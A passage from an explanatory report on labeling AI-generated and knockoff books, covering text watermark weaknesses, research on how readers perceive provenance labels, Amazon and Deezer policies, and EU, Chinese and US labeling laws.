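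Rewriting the book with a second, unwatermarked model would be much more effective. If it replaced 90% of the words, only 1% of the pairs would survive, and the book would have about 200 extra green words, which could easily occur by chance. OpenAI raised this weakness in August 2024 when it explained why it hadn't released a text watermark it had developed. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Sellers can also avoid watermarks by running a freely downloadable model without one.

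### Do people notice and understand the labels?

Almost all the research on provenance labels, which describe where content came from, uses images, headlines or social media posts. It suggests that people often miss small labels and read too much into the ones they see.

In February 2026, *Media Integrity and Authentication* compared how five platforms displayed one AI-generated image with a valid content credential. LinkedIn showed the credential icon automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label only after the user opted in. On all five, viewers had to select the icon or label to learn more. If a bookshop copied the opt-in approach, sellers would decide whether to show the label, and those selling knockoffs would have a reason not to.

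People don't always notice visible labels. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) interviewed 28 sighted and blind people, who often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels and relied on titles, descriptions and comments instead. Shoppers would probably also miss a label listed with a book's page count and dimensions, but notice the same words in the title or on the cover.

Viewers who see a label may not be able to tell whether it is correct. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), participants looked at faces for up to four seconds each, but neither their brain activity nor their eye movements showed clear sensitivity to whether a face was real or AI-generated. The paper raises the concern that automatic labeling systems make mistakes viewers can't catch, especially in search results, where they spend less time on each item.

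In a 2023 experiment by K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues with 595 people in the US and UK, provenance information often helped participants doubt deceptive images, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures. But an incomplete or invalid record sometimes led them to disbelieve honest images. Participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. A reader could make the same mistake with a health guide by taking a valid publisher's signature as evidence that the advice is sound.

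People also make the opposite mistake, treating AI labels as warnings that the content is false. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI label with a graded "provenance density" score, which participants used as a cue to the evidence behind a text. The score helped people tell true from false better than the plain label or no label did. One participant said the AI banner "seemed like a warning vs being informative." The study also cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024), in which AI labels made people doubt headlines that were true or human-written. A graded score could suit books on history or medicine, where readers care about the evidence, but it wouldn't identify who wrote the book.

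*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,300 people in the US and EU. Participants were less likely to believe accurate claims shown with labeled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabeled human-made images. The second effect resembles the implied truth effect that Pennycook and colleagues found with news headlines.

Labels have less effect on what people do than on what they believe. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), in its review of earlier research, distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. In work by Wittenberg and colleagues, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only described the AI origin hardly changed people's intention to engage with a post, while those with a warning were better at discouraging sharing. None of these studies measured purchases,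 but the result fits the payment experiment in which an AI label lowered a story's ratings and did not change what people offered to pay. It also suggests that shoppers might react more to "Not by Joanna Stern" than to "Made with AI."

### What shops tell buyers

Amazon has required sellers on Kindle Direct Publishing to declare AI-generated content since September 2023. Its *Content Guidelines* define this as text, images or translations created by an AI tool, even if the seller edited them heavily afterwards. Sellers don't have to declare AI-assisted work, where they wrote the text themselves and used AI to improve it or suggest ideas. A novelist who rewrites every page of a chatbot's draft must therefore tell Amazon, while one who has a chatbot refine their own draft doesn't have to, although an AI detector might flag the second book more strongly.

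Amazon's guidelines don't provide for showing buyers what a seller declared about AI use. This also makes false declarations harder to catch, because a reader who finds a chatbot's remark left in a book can't see whether the seller disclosed the use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that the reliability of a self-declared label depends on social enforcement. Amazon has moderators and software to enforce its rules, but readers can't help check declarations they can't see.

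Sellers who rely most on AI may also see the least reason to declare it. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, described hypothetical reading and writing situations to 727 people. Readers considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer let AI take the lead, readers considered it more necessary and writers less. The text's purpose (learning, entertainment or judging the writer) made no overall difference, so readers may expect disclosure in novels as much as in textbooks. The study measured opinions, not whether anyone actually disclosed.

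Amazon's guidelines also restrict a common type of knockoff, companion books such as summaries and study guides. Outside the US, companion books based on copyrighted works need the rights holder's written permission. The rule doesn't apply in the US, so it wouldn't have stopped the "summaries" of Marie Arana's *LatinoLand*.

Amazon has repeatedly tightened its limits on new titles. It set a limit of three a day in September 2023, Publishers Weekly reported, and switched to ten a week in 2025. Since September 21, 2026, the limit has been two per format per week, according to *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026). An account that could once add 1,095 e-books a year, and later 520, can now add 104. Bill Johns couldn't publish 445 e-books in a year under this rule. The 13 "Blake Whiting" books, which appeared in one week, would take seven weeks to release as e-books from one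 account.

The limit hurts sellers who upload many books more than it hurts those who copy a single famous one. It could still slow someone copying one book if Amazon usually finds the fakes. If Amazon removes nine out of ten knockoffs, a seller needs ten uploads on average for one to survive, which now takes five weeks for e-books. By then, the publicity around a new title has usually faded. Sellers with several accounts could avoid the delay, and the limit doesn't affect books already on sale.

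Some booksellers favor telling readers when a book was made with AI. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes a small book platform that puts an "AI disclosed" tag on covers. Readers can open the tag to see whether the author used AI for the writing, cover, editing, translation or something else. The book's own page adds that the disclosure is self-reported and unverified, which should reduce the risk that readers take it as proof. But the tag on the cover looks the same whether AI wrote the novel or only proofread it. James Daunt, the chief executive of the bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, said in May 2026 that he would stock an AI-written book if the cover said so. The Blog Herald (2026) reported a backlash to the remark, which suggests that some readers want shops to refuse these books, not just label them.

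The music streaming service Deezer uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks instead of relying on uploaders' honesty. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. In its October 2026 announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer said that it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the share is low because listeners don't want AI music or because few people find tracks that Deezer doesn't recommend.

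A bookshop could copy Deezer's approach, but it would make more mistakes. Deezer labels tracks that are entirely AI-generated, while many books mix human and AI prose. Detectors missed nearly all the excerpts from models fine-tuned on an author's books, so the most convincing imitations could appear without a label and stay in the recommendations. Demotion would still reduce sales of the crude fakes that shops now sometimes advertise, and a shop could demote a book without publicly accusing its author. But if the shop demoted a book by mistake, the author might never find out why it stopped selling.

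### Which labeling laws reach books?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets the main European labeling rules, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. A July 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply, so the duty now covers the chatbots that people use to write books. It doesn't require bookshops to look for the marks or show buyers what they find, and a determined seller can remove most marks from text.

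Article 50 separately requires people and companies that use AI professionally to disclose AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This rule does not cover a romance novel, but it might cover a guide to vaccines or a biography of a politician. It exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Traditional publishers will nearly always meet that condition, and self-published authors can probably meet it too by reviewing the manuscript and taking responsibility for it. The disclosure requirement therefore applies mainly to nonfiction that nobody has reviewed, whose sellers are often the hardest to trace.

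The EU rule on deepfakes is stricter because it has no such exemption for editorial review, but it covers only images, audio and video, so it doesn't apply to prose that imitates an author. It could apply to an AI-generated portrait of Eric Topol on a fake cookbook or to an audiobook in a cloned voice.

China's labeling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, go further. AI services must put a visible notice on generated text and add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Anyone who posts AI-generated content online must declare it, and online platforms must check for labels and mark content they suspect is AI-generated. The rules also ban people from maliciously removing or forging labels. They don't exempt fiction or text under editorial responsibility, so they probably cover online novels and e-books. They probably don't cover printed books, since they concern online services. A seller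 could exploit a provision that lets an AI service supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

Neither the EU nor the Chinese rules require proof that the named author wrote a book or agreed to its sale. Someone could label a fake Jane Friedman guide "AI-generated" and comply with the labeling rules while misusing her name.

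The US has no general federal rule that requires AI labels on books. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to build disclosures into generated images, video and audio, but not text.
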